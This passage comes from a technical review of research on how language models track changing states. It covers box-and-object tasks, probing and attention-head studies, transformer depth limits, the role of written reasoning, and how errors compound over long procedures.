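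Newer models also do much better when nothing changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the complete stored data of a piece of software, one command and the code that carries it out, and asked what the data would be after the command ran. The models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (all since superseded), answered without written reasoning. They were right 97.5% to 100% of the time when the command changed nothing, but all seven did much worse when it changed something. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, was right 22% of the time with one or two changes and 4% with seven or more. An answer counted as right only if every stored value matched, and some commands use values, such as the time of day, that the model may have no way of knowing.

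### Short stories and a comparison with people

The studies described so far have no human scores to compare with the models'. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) provided some in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*. They also argued that a list of numbered boxes is more like a program to execute than a text to understand, and that most people would need pen and paper to follow it.

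The study used very short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Sophia puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and then moves the photo to a bag. The question is where the key is. The stories had five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places.

The researchers tested 48 native English speakers on the first four levels. Participants had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer, either by writing the place or choosing between two options. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, which left 41 people for the written answers and 43 for the choices. Accuracy fell from 87.2% at the first level to 65.0% at the fourth on the written answers, and from 89.0% to 76.0% on the choices.

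More complex stories are also longer, so people might have forgotten objects from earlier in the text. To check this, the researchers varied which object they asked about. Complexity still had a clear effect, but how recently the object had appeared made no statistically significant difference. The main difficulty seems to have been the number of things to track.

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two open models from 2024, stayed near 100% at all five levels. For smaller models, the researchers mostly compared the probabilities that a model gave to two possible next sentences, only one of which had the character pick up the object from the right place. Accuracy in the Pythia family of open models rose from 53.5% (barely above chance) at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. It reached the human level at 410 million, a small fraction of the size at which Kim and colleagues had found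 that models reliably tracked boxes.

To rule out guesses based on where things usually are, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the keys and photos with improbable objects, such as a volcano or happiness, or with invented words such as "kel" and "bood", which have no usual place for a model to have learned. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original, even though the models assigned the new stories much lower probability.

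The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because they had to answer quickly and largely from memory, while a model can use every word of the story as it answers. Kim and Schuster had argued that a proper comparison would let people reread the text, and reported that they had no trouble with the boxes themselves when they could reread it.

### Whether the boxes are too hard or the stories too easy

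The boxes task understates some models' tracking ability. The clearest evidence is the effect of two worked examples on Llama 3.1 70B. Models also lose marks for partly correct answers because they must name every object in a box.

But the stories are easier for a reason unrelated to natural language. In all the examples that Drożdż and Heilbron print for the written question, the last sentence that moves the object also names its final place. Sophia's key is in the box because the last sentence about the key puts it there, so a reader could find that sentence and ignore the rest of the story. Invented words do not prevent this, since "kel" is as easy to find as "key". Working out the contents of Box 6 is harder, because the reader has to combine the knife from the starting description with the guitar from the third operation and leave out the glass.

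The choice between two next sentences can be easier still. In some of the printed examples, the wrong sentence has the character take the object from a place the story never mentioned, so a preference for words already in the story would favour the right one. Scores based on probabilities can also mislead in other ways. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) describes how BabyLM, a challenge for small language models, includes the boxes task in its 2026 tests as a choice between continuations. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that models of one type scored about 42% on this task before any training, far above chance, because of the length and frequency of the answer options. The smallest Pythia model, which is of a different type, scored close to chance on the stories, so they show no sign of this particular problem.

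The results also conflict less than they appear to. In the printed stories, the object asked about changes place at most twice. Llama 3.1 70B, given worked examples, was right 91.5% of the time after one operation on a box and 78.6% after two, which is not hugely below its successor's near-perfect score on the stories. The low scores come from boxes with many changes, which the stories do not include. So even small models can probably find the last stated place of an object, but large open models from 2024 that answered directly were unreliable at combining several changes. Neither study asked both kinds of question about the same text, which would show how much the format matters. The stories also do not show that training on code is unnecessary, because Pythia's training data included some code.

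Both tests cover only location. Drożdż and Heilbron chose moves because the correct answer is then not in doubt, and the boxes have no lids to open or switches to turn on. In the peas example, finding the last step that mentions the burner would show that it is on, but finding the last step that mentions the pot would not show that it is hot.

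## How a language model works out the current state

A model that correctly lists the contents of Box 6 could have found them in two ways. It could have tracked all seven boxes, updating their contents at every step, or it could have waited until the question named Box 6 and only then gathered the steps that affect it. In a kitchen, a model using the first method would track the burner whether or not anyone asked about it, while a model using the second would work out the burner's state only if something prompted it to.

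### Layers and attention

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 of them. Every token enters the bottom layer as a list of numbers, and each layer revises that list. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, at the words "Box 1" in a question, one head might copy information from the text's previous mention of Box 1. The model predicts the next token from the numbers the top layer produces for the final token.

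Information moves only upwards through the layers and forwards through the text. When the model processes the sentence "Put the watch into Box 1", the numbers it computes can't depend on which box a later question names, and it can't revise them after reading the question. If the model kept a running record of what the boxes contain, the record would have to cover every box.

### Probes for every box and for one box

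Tang and colleagues looked for such a picture in Code Llama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B, using their reworded boxes task. In one text, Box 1 starts with a peach, and someone adds a watch and moves in an apple from Box 0. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the researchers read the activations at the final "the".

The researchers trained two sets of 100 probes, with one probe in each set for each possible object. The whole-state probes were trained to predict which of the seven boxes held the object, or that none did. The queried-box probes were trained to predict only whether the object was in the box named in the question.

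In Code Llama, the whole-state probes were right for less than 30% of the objects in the text, compared with about 12% for guessing. The queried-box probes were right for almost 90%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Other probes accurately identified which objects the text had mentioned, so the activations held some information about the rest of the scene, but it was not organised by box. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

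The 90% figure makes the probes look better than they are, because most objects in a text are not in the queried box, so a probe that always predicted "no" would also score well. The queried-box probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of their positive predictions were correct. When the researchers instead read the activations at the box number in each operation, probes for that box's current contents found only 29% of the objects, and only 13% of their positive predictions were correct. So the model seems to assemble most of a box's contents only after the question names the box.

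Tang and colleagues found that the box's earlier and final contents became readable at about the same layers in both models. This suggests that the model combines all the relevant steps at once. If it worked through them in order at that point, one layer after another, the earlier contents should show up in lower layers and the final contents in higher ones.

These probes can detect only information stored in a simple, linear form, so they can't rule out that the model keeps a running record of the state in a more complicated form. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change the activations and see what happens to the answer.

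### How the model handles "put"

To find out how Code Llama adds an object to a box, the researchers ran it on one text, replaced the output of a single attention head with that head's output on another text, and measured how much the probability of the right object changed. Repeating this across the heads revealed a chain of four stages:

1. In "Put the watch into Box 1", heads at the box number link the box to the object.
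2. In the question, heads at the box number attend to the earlier mention of the same number.
3. At the final token, heads pick up where in the text the linked object stands.
4. In later layers, other heads at the final token attend to the object in that place and make the model more likely to name it.

The opening description ("the peach is in Box 1") passes through the same four stages. The two chains use mostly different heads in the first two stages, but the model still found the objects when the researchers exchanged the first-stage heads. Putting a watch into Box 1 therefore creates a new binding, or link between an object and a box, and leaves the old one unchanged, rather than revising a stored list of contents.

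Another experiment showed that the third stage passes on an object's position in the text, not its name. In one text, Box 1 held an orange, which was the second object in the description, and a pear, which was the first object put into a box. In another text, Box 1 held an apple and a photo, while the second object in the description was a piece of jade and the first object put into a box was a map. When the researchers copied activations from the model's middle layers from the first text into the second, the model tended to name the jade and the map, which had the same positions as the orange and the pear but were in the wrong boxes.

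A complete answer needs both the old binding and the new one, but Code Llama is poor at combining them. After a single put step, the first object it listed was correct 91% of the time, but its full list was correct only 19% of the time. It usually named either the object from the description or the newly added one, but not both. Tang and colleagues traced the heads in cases where the first object was right, so the four stages explain how the model finds an object but not why it leaves out the others.

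### How the model handles "remove"

Removal is a different problem because the model has to disregard an earlier sentence, still in the text, that placed the object in the box. The researchers compared the model's scores for each object with and without a sentence such as "Remove the apple from Box 0". Adding the sentence slightly raised the scores of most objects in the text. The apple's score rose least, so it fell behind the others in the ranking. It also fell behind, though less, when the question was about a box other than the one in the removal sentence.

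That suggested that the model uses a tag to mark an object as removed. To look for it, Tang and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a given object had never been in a given box, was in it now, or had left it. The probes could read this from both the word for the object and the box number in the sentence describing the removal. When the researchers erased the signal at the word "apple", the model named the apple again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect.

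The model therefore has information about which box the object left, but the signal that controls its answer is attached only to the object. The model in effect treats "remove the apple from Box 0" as "leave out the apple", the shortcut that the original boxes task allows. When an object is moved, the model combines the two mechanisms by putting a remove tag on the object and creating a new link to the box it enters.

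Code Llama and Llama 3.1 70B both pushed removed objects down the ranking when the question was about another box. Their training on program code is probably not the cause, because Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which Tang and colleagues class as models without such training, did the same. The smaller Llama 2 7B did not clearly do so.

### Three failures that the tag predicts

If the tag applies everywhere, the model should fail whenever an object leaves one box but remains in, or returns to, another. The researchers wrote 300 test items for each of three such situations, including the two pills and the returning object described earlier. The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out, and how often erasing the tag brought it back in those cases.

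| Situation | Example | Left out, Code Llama 13B | Left out, Llama 3.1 70B | Brought back, Code Llama 13B | Brought back, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object is not in the box named | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
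| The object leaves and comes back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The hat example shows the mechanism most directly. Box 0 holds a pill, Box 3 holds a hat, and the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0. Under the update rule, the step's precondition is false because the hat is not in Box 0, so the step can't be carried out and Box 3 should still contain the hat. But the model attaches a remove tag to the word "hat" in the instruction, which makes the hat a less likely answer whichever box the question names. When asked about Box 3, the model therefore leaves out the hat, even though the link between the hat and Box 3 is intact.

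That answer might be defensible if the writer meant Box 3 and got the number wrong. The case of the two pills allows no such explanation, so its rates are better evidence of a fault. The two models performed differently in the case of the peach. Llama 3.1 70B almost always accounted for the later step that put the peach back, so however it uses the tag, it can override the tag when a later step contradicts it.

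The repair is only a proof of concept. Tang and colleagues erased the tag at a single layer, reported the best layer for each case, and tested the repair only where the model had already made the mistake. Erasing every remove tag would make the model name objects that really had left the box, so users would need to know beforehand which removals to cancel. The 50% in the last row also comes from very few cases, because Llama 3.1 70B made the mistake in only about 1% of 300 items.

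The tag also doesn't explain every mistake about removals. In ordinary examples, Code Llama pushed the removed object down the ranking about as strongly when it answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. The researchers could not trace the rest of the mechanism.

### Swaps change how the model looks up an object

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied swaps and also found that models do most of the computation when they answer. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Someone swaps the items in Boxes S and R, and the question is what Box R contains.

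Oh and Demberg proposed that a model keeps the original contents and redirects the question, rather than updating a running picture of the boxes when it reads the swap. Suppose the three boxes are labeled 0, 1 and 2, and each object has the label of the box it started in. The swap gives a lookup rule that changes 0 to 1, changes 1 to 0, and leaves 2 alone. A question about Box R starts with label 0, the rule changes it to 1, and the model retrieves the sock, which has had label 1 from the beginning.

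To test this, they copied activations between pairs of texts that differed in one detail. Information about the sock reached the answer from where the text first mentioned the sock, without passing through an updated entry for Box R. Information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence. Copying activations had a larger effect at the end of the prompt than at the end of the swap sentence, which is consistent with the model applying the swap mainly when it answers.

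In Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model from 2024, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time. The full model scored 100%, and a random set of 38 heads scored 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects. Oh and Demberg also replaced the attention pattern of one group of heads with the pattern from a text in which the answer was in a different position. The rabbit was in that position in the original text, and the model's score for it rose sharply. The content of the other text did not carry over, so these heads determine which position the model attends to.

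Three other Gemma and Llama models behaved similarly, although they encode the links somewhat differently. Adding boxes and an irrelevant swap did not change the results. Oh and Demberg see their findings as consistent with those of Tang and colleagues. But one relevant swap requires only one redirection. A long series of swaps involving the same box would be much harder to handle this way.

### Models trained to compose rearrangements

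Models can learn to combine a long series of changes if their training requires it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small models, mainly GPT-2 and Pythia, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. A five-digit code describes each rearrangement of five objects by giving the new position of the object in each place. The code 42315 moves the first object to position 4 and the fourth to position 1, and leaves the others in place.

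Here is what happens to objects A to E when 12534 follows 42315.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Order in the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | ABCDE |
| After 42315 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | DBCAE |
| After 12534 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | DBAEC |

The last row of positions, 32514, is itself a rearrangement, so one code can replace the two steps. A model can therefore combine steps without the objects' starting positions. In an associative scan, the model combines neighbouring steps into pairs, then pairs into fours, then fours into eights. Each round doubles the number of steps covered, so seven rounds are enough for 100 steps, whereas processing them one at a time would take about 100 rounds.

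Li and colleagues found signs of this scan in some of their models. Other models first worked out whether the combined rearrangement was odd or even. Any rearrangement can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and it is called odd or even according to the number of swaps. The code 42315 is one swap and 12534 is two, so together they make three swaps and the result is odd. Knowing this rules out half of the 120 possible orders of five objects, and the models then used a scan-like procedure to choose among the remaining 60.

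Models that used only the scan generally handled long sequences better. The method a model learned could depend on incidental details such as the order of its training examples. Neither kind of model updated the state one step at a time, so even a model that tracks every change correctly may not work through a recipe step by step as a cook does.

Tang and colleagues suggest one reason why their models did not combine steps in this way. Their texts name each object that moves, so a model can often find the answer by looking for names, which a code such as 42315 does not contain. The models were also trained differently. Li and colleagues trained theirs to give the complete order of the objects after every one of the 100 steps, while Code Llama and Llama 3.1 70B learned mostly by predicting ordinary text, which rarely requires a full description of the scene. Li and colleagues leave open whether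 models use either method for situations described in natural language.

### How many updates fit into a fixed number of layers

Some kinds of tracking need more layers as the number of steps grows. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) compares a light switch with a set of five balls. To work out whether a light is on after many flips, one only needs to know whether the number of flips is odd, and their order doesn't matter. The balls are harder to track because one has to take the swaps into account in the right order. For example, if someone swaps balls 1 and 3, and then balls 3 and 5, ball 5 ends up where ball 1 started.

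Merrill and colleagues argue that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the balls through every possible sequence of swaps. Such a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. Tracking five balls is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹, which allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The argument depends on the conjecture that the two classes differ, which most specialists believe.

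The same limit applies to Mamba and S4, two designs that seem better suited to tracking because they pass a summary forward from token to token. Older recurrent networks don't have this limit and can learn the task with a single layer, because each update can depend on the previous state in a more complicated way.

These results concern sequences of unlimited length, and real procedures are short. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how many layers are enough for *n* updates to a system with a fixed number of possible states:

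layers = 4 × log₂(*n*) + 5

Ignoring rounding, 32 layers are enough for about 107 updates and 80 layers for about 440,000. When models with 6 to 24 layers were trained to track rearrangements of five objects, each doubling of the sequence length required about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. Doubling the width of the layers helped far less, adding only about seven steps to the sequence length the models could track.

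The formula shows what a transformer could do with ideal settings, not what any particular model has learned to do. Still, it suggests that models don't fail on recipes because they have too few layers. Llama 3.1 70B has far more layers than the formula requires for seven operations, yet it often failed the boxes task at that length. In principle, it could avoid those mistakes by using its existing layers better.

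Many household changes are also easier to track than the balls. Switching a burner off leaves it off whatever happened before, so only the last instruction matters. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), leading models did well on two easier classes of task: changes that never reverse, such as cracking an egg, and steps that have no further effect when repeated, such as switching on a burner that is already on. On harder classes, which include counting flips and rearranging objects, the same models did no better than guessing once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. A recipe is far shorter than that, but a household robot's log for a week might be that long.

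### Why written reasoning helps

Written notes serve as a memory, and they also let a model get around the limit on layers. Within a single pass, a result from the top layer can't return to a lower one. But when the model writes "the burner is on", those words enter at the bottom layer, so the model can use all its layers to work out the next step from that result. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning in language models, describes each written token as an extra pass through all the layers.

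For the hardest tracking problems, a short note at the end is not enough, and a model may need to write a note about every step. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer can solve tracking problems that have a fixed number of possible states if the number of written tokens grows in proportion to the length of the input. If the number of tokens grows only logarithmically, the paper shows that the model stays within TC⁰ and gains essentially nothing on these problems. The proofs described in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) typically have the model store the current state in the written tokens and update it step by step. They show that suitable settings exist, but not that training will find them.

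Models seem able to use the method. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) gave models the rules of an imaginary machine with four states and a stream of words, each of which could change the machine's state. In another task, they had to follow a long chain of pointers from one word to the next. In both tasks, the model could put every intermediate value into words. Most of the models tested had not broken down by the longest sequences, and the only two failures came after 276 updates in the first task and 299 links in the second. Written reasoning helped much less with counting identical items, where the intermediate value is harder to express at each step.

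Tang and colleagues suggest another possible reason that notes help. In the models they studied, the signal at the box number, which ties a removal to a particular box, becomes harder to read as operations accumulate, while the tag on the object stays strong. Notes would break a long procedure into stretches short enough for the box-specific signal to stay readable. But erasing that signal had no effect on the models' answers, and the researchers did not test written reasoning, so they have not shown that notes make a model use the signal.

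### How much newer models do without writing

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much sequential work a model can do without writing it down. It sets an upper limit on the longest chain of basic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a model can perform between one written token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the limit is 4,490 operations at 1 billion parameters and 11,662 at 27 billion, so a model 27 times larger has a limit only about 2.6 times higher. Each update to a state takes many such operations, so these figures do not translate directly into a number of recipe steps.

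*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) applied a related measure to a range of open models. The measured values mostly followed the number of layers and have grown only slowly over recent years.

Newer models nevertheless make better use of that room. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions that require several facts in sequence and made them answer immediately. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

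| Model | Two facts in sequence | Three facts in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60 | 34 |

No model did much better than chance with four facts. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt suppressed it indirectly and allows for a small chance that some of it went undetected. The figures for Gemini and Opus 4 also come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without them, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. The added numbers give the model more tokens at which to compute in parallel, but they can't store intermediate results because the model doesn't choose them.

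Recalling facts is probably harder than tracking objects in a text, because the text supplies the facts. When Greenblatt put the relevant lookup tables in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 was always right on chains of two or three links and right more than 75% of the time on chains of four. Following links through a table is closer to tracking than recall is, although nothing in the table changes. Newer models have since replaced the models tested and may manage longer chains.

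Models that write out their reasoning still seem to compute much of the answer as they write. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that on simple tasks, activations early in the written reasoning sometimes predicted the final answer. On tasks that combine several steps, activations predicted it reliably only in the last one or two written steps.

### States that no question asks about

If a model works out a box's contents only when a question names the box, it may never work out the contents of the others. Tang and colleagues raise this possibility, citing evidence that models tend to compute only what matters for the current goal. They suggest that a model may not fully track the state of the world when nobody has asked a question. They also cite research suggesting that ordinary training does little to make a model learn information that the task does not need.

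A language model planning a household task often needs the state of only some objects to write a step. A request for hot peas on the table concerns the peas and, indirectly, the pot. To write the last step, "carry the pot to the table", the model needs to locate the pot and the table. It doesn't need to work out whether the burner is on, so the burner could stay on as a latent failure even if the model would answer correctly when asked about it.

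This extension to planners is a hypothesis. Tang and colleagues tested models that completed a sentence about boxes without written reasoning. A planner writes its own steps, and referring back to the earlier text with each new sentence could help it track state. Written reasoning could also help by letting it list what is still on. And many recipes end by telling the cook to turn off the heat, so a planner may include that step without having tracked the burner.

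To separate these possibilities, researchers could have a model write a plan that leaves a burner on, then train probes to read the burner's state from the model's activations at the end of the plan, with and without a question about the burner. If the hypothesis is right, the probes should do much better with the question, and the model should often answer correctly that the burner is still on, even though its own plan never turns it off.

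## What makes tracking break down

Longer procedures usually have more steps, more facts to track, and more dependencies among those facts. Suppose the cook making hot peas adds a sauce. The recipe gains steps and a second pot with its own place, fill and temperature. It may also gain a dependency, because if the stove has only one working burner, the sauce can't go on until the peas come off. If a model then loses track of the kitchen, its score alone does not show which of the three increases caused the error.

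Even the number of steps is hard to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two external changes: it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Errors can also lengthen a run, because failed attempts add steps and can turn a job that needs 20 operations into one of 80.

### The arithmetic of compounding error

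Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake spoils the result. The chance of getting through *n* steps without a mistake is then

*p*ⁿ

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of 50 correct steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps at which the chance of a perfect run falls to one half:

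*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

This gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points, which would barely show up in a test of single steps, makes the model reliable for about ten times as many steps.

According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), the best-known version of this argument about language models came from the computer scientist Yann LeCun in 2023. The argument assumes that the chance of error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that a model never recovers once it has gone wrong.

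Dropping the second assumption changes the outcome a great deal. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, analyse a model that goes wrong with probability *e* at each step and, once wrong, recovers with probability *c*. Over a long run, the share of wrong states settles at the point where as many go wrong as recover:

share wrong = *e* / (*e* + *c*)

With a 1% chance of error and a 9% chance of recovery at each step, the state is wrong 10% of the time, however long the procedure. Without recovery, the state eventually becomes wrong and stays wrong. Futuhi and Sturtevant also show that, under their assumptions, the chance of error rises if irrelevant text accumulates in the model's input.

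Ordinary procedures include many steps that correct a reader's earlier mistakes. A reader who wrongly thinks the burner is off will be right again as soon as the recipe says to turn it off. But if the reader is wrong about who is holding an apple, another swap only moves the mistake to a different person.

### What happens when only the steps increase

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that requires no planning and has only ever one number to track, a running total. The model has a dictionary that gives each word a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to the total. The researchers tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families without written reasoning. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half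 of its runs.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. It may have fallen because the text grew longer or because the text contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the whole history was correct, and it fell further as they planted more errors. Earlier errors affected larger models no less than smaller ones, but did not affect models that reason before answering. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one answer, and Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from the same year, could carry out 432.

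Reasoning does not make the simple formula correct, however. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and three other models repetitive tasks to do without tools. One task was to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. No letter depends on any other, so there is no state to track, and errors might be expected to occur independently. But on all 19 combinations of model and task that the researchers analysed, accuracy stayed high for short strings and then fell much more steeply than the formula allows. The drop came at lengths between 7 and 344, depending on the model and task, which is far shorter than the text the models can take in. Hou and colleagues leave the cause open.

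Steps also differ in difficulty. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the winning strategy for two puzzles and had them make each move in a separate call, given only the current position, so that neither a long text nor earlier mistakes could interfere. Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, takes 4,095 moves with 12 disks. OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of no more than 8% on any move. Checkers Jumping, in which two groups of pieces change places along a row, takes only 168 moves with 12 pieces on each side. o4-mini was almost always right on most of these moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few.

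When errors are scattered, asking the model several times and taking the most common answer removes many of them. This voting did not help on the hard moves, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer. With 13 pieces on each side, o4-mini never solved Checkers Jumping by voting on single moves, but it succeeded in 76% of runs when it also looked several moves ahead. The hard moves differed between models. Recipes may have hard steps too, such as throwing away or dividing an ingredient.

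### Swaps compared with light switches

Besides the test with three people in a line described earlier, Rezaee and colleagues used two other tasks. In one, one person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing, and pairs of them swap what they are holding. In the other, three rooms each have a light, and five switches turn particular lights on or off. Switch 1, for example, turns on the light in room A and turns off the light in room B. Each task has up to ten updates, and the researchers ran 50 cases of each.

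The three tasks have similar numbers of steps and facts, but the facts depend on one another in different ways. The result of a swap depends on where things were before it, but pressing a switch sets a light to on or off regardless of its earlier state, so only the last press that affects a room matters. The table shows the percentage of Llama 3 70B's answers that were correct.

| Updates | Line, direct answer | Line, written reasoning | Hands, direct answer | Hands, written reasoning | Lights, direct answer | Lights, written reasoning |
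|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 86 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| 2 | 54 | 88 | 58 | 72 | 90 | 98 |
| 5 | 66 | 90 | 32 | 82 | 88 | 98 |
| 10 | 52 | 84 | 24 | 62 | 68 | 98 |

Guessing would be right about half the time for the line and the lights, and a third of the time for the hands. When Llama answered directly, it did no better than guessing on the line after two swaps, but it was still right about 90% of the time after two presses of a switch.

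The compounding formula predicts poorly here. Llama was always right about the hands after one swap, so the formula predicts that it would always be right after two, but it was right only 58% of the time. Two swaps seem to be a different kind of problem from one, because the model has to work out the result of the first before applying the second. The pattern for Mixtral, an older open model, looks more like recovery in the lights task. With written reasoning, its accuracy fell from 97% after one press to 75% after four, then stopped falling and was 78% after ten. With 50 cases per task, differences of a few points mean little.

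GPT-4o was right at least 90% of the time on all three tasks at every length with at least one update, whether or not it was asked to reason in writing. But its answers grew longer as the number of updates increased, even without being asked to explain. Rezaee and colleagues conclude that it often reasoned in writing anyway, so its scores are not evidence that it could track the swaps without doing so.

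Another version of the line task better isolates the effect of dependency between people's positions. Each person moves a stated number of units left or right instead of swapping places with someone. Models that wrote out their reasoning did better on this version, even though it requires arithmetic. They could add up one person's moves and ignore everyone else, whereas a swap makes each person's position depend on another's. The study provides weaker evidence about the effect of the number of facts, because accuracy held up with five people in the line only as the share of easy questions rose.

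### Many states or many rules

*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested models on finite-state machines, which are always in one of a fixed number of states and change state according to listed rules. For example, the action "red" might move the machine from state "cat" to state "desk". The words are arbitrary, so everyday knowledge doesn't help. At each turn, the model receives an action and gives the new state.

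Turn accuracy measures whether the model applied the latest rule correctly to its own previous answer, even if that answer was wrong. Task accuracy measures whether every answer so far was right. On a machine with four states and five actions, Qwen3-235B, the largest model in a comparison of Qwen models, reached a task accuracy of only about 50%. Turn accuracy in the smaller models fell over the course of a run. If errors were independent, it should not have fallen, because each turn is judged from the model's own previous answer. Samiei and colleagues give the same explanation as Sinha and colleagues, that the model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely.

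Samiei and colleagues then compared two machines with 80 rules each, one with two states and 40 actions and the other with 40 states and two actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025, had a task accuracy of about 50% after 50 steps on the first machine and 100% on the second. If the chance of error were constant, an error rate of about 1.4% per step would be enough to produce the 50% result. They suggest that the model had trouble finding the right rule rather than remembering the state. For each state, it had to choose among 40 very similar rules on the first machine but only two on the second.

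The number of possible states is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. In both machines the model has to track only one fact, the current state, while in a kitchen many facts are true at once. Samiei and colleagues also gave the model two actions in a single turn on the four-state machine. Performance collapsed when the model answered directly and was much better when it could write down the state between actions. The results were similar with two hand swaps.

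### Changing the number of facts and their dependencies separately

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, varied the number of facts and the strength of their dependencies independently. They built three simulators that record the true state after every action:

- In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms, containers and slots to complete a series of goals in order.
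- In GraphNav, it has to reach a particular room through doors that may require keys or switches, while ignoring paths that lead nowhere useful.
- In ToolDAG, it runs software tools, each of which needs results that earlier tools have produced.

State size is the number of things the agent has to track, such as rooms, containers and objects. State dependency is the number of conditions in the current state that an action depends on. In the kitchen, taking out the peas depends only on the freezer being open and the peas being inside. If the freezer also had a lock and the key were in a drawer, the same action would depend on more conditions.

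The main experiment combined four state sizes (5, 10, 20 and 40) with four levels of dependency (1, 2, 4 and 6), with 100 runs for each of the 16 combinations. The agent, which had up to 40 steps, was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. Song and Cai compared it with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

At each step, the agent called its language model three times. In the first call, the model read the agent's state record and chose an action. After the simulator carried out the action, the model updated the record in the second call from what the agent observed. In the third, it checked the action for mistakes but could not change it. The agent therefore maintained a record of the whole state instead of working out facts only when asked, and the researchers could compare that record with the true state at every step.

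In StatefulPuzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with a state size of 5 and never with 20 or more. At a size of 10, it did worse as dependency increased. State size and dependency both mattered throughout GraphNav. In ToolDAG, dependency lowered success even at the smallest size, and both Haiku and GPT-4o-mini quickly failed as the state grew. GPT-4o-mini handled larger states than Haiku in all three simulators. In separate tests, the number of steps also had a significant effect, but the number of available actions had no clear effect. In the state machines, by contrast, having 40 actions instead of two hurt performance a lot, possibly because each action had its own arbitrary rule that the model had to find in a list.

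### Whether the state or the action fails first

Song and Cai then asked what went wrong first in the runs that collapsed. They defined two moments:

- State failure is the first step at which the agent's record, averaged over a short window of steps, agrees with less than half of the true state.
- Action failure is the first step at which the agent chooses an action whose preconditions are false in the true state. This is an immediate failure, because the agent can't carry out the action.

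The table covers collapsed runs near the point where success drops, and only those in which both failures occurred.

| Simulator | Model | Runs | State first | Same step | Action first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulPuzzle | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
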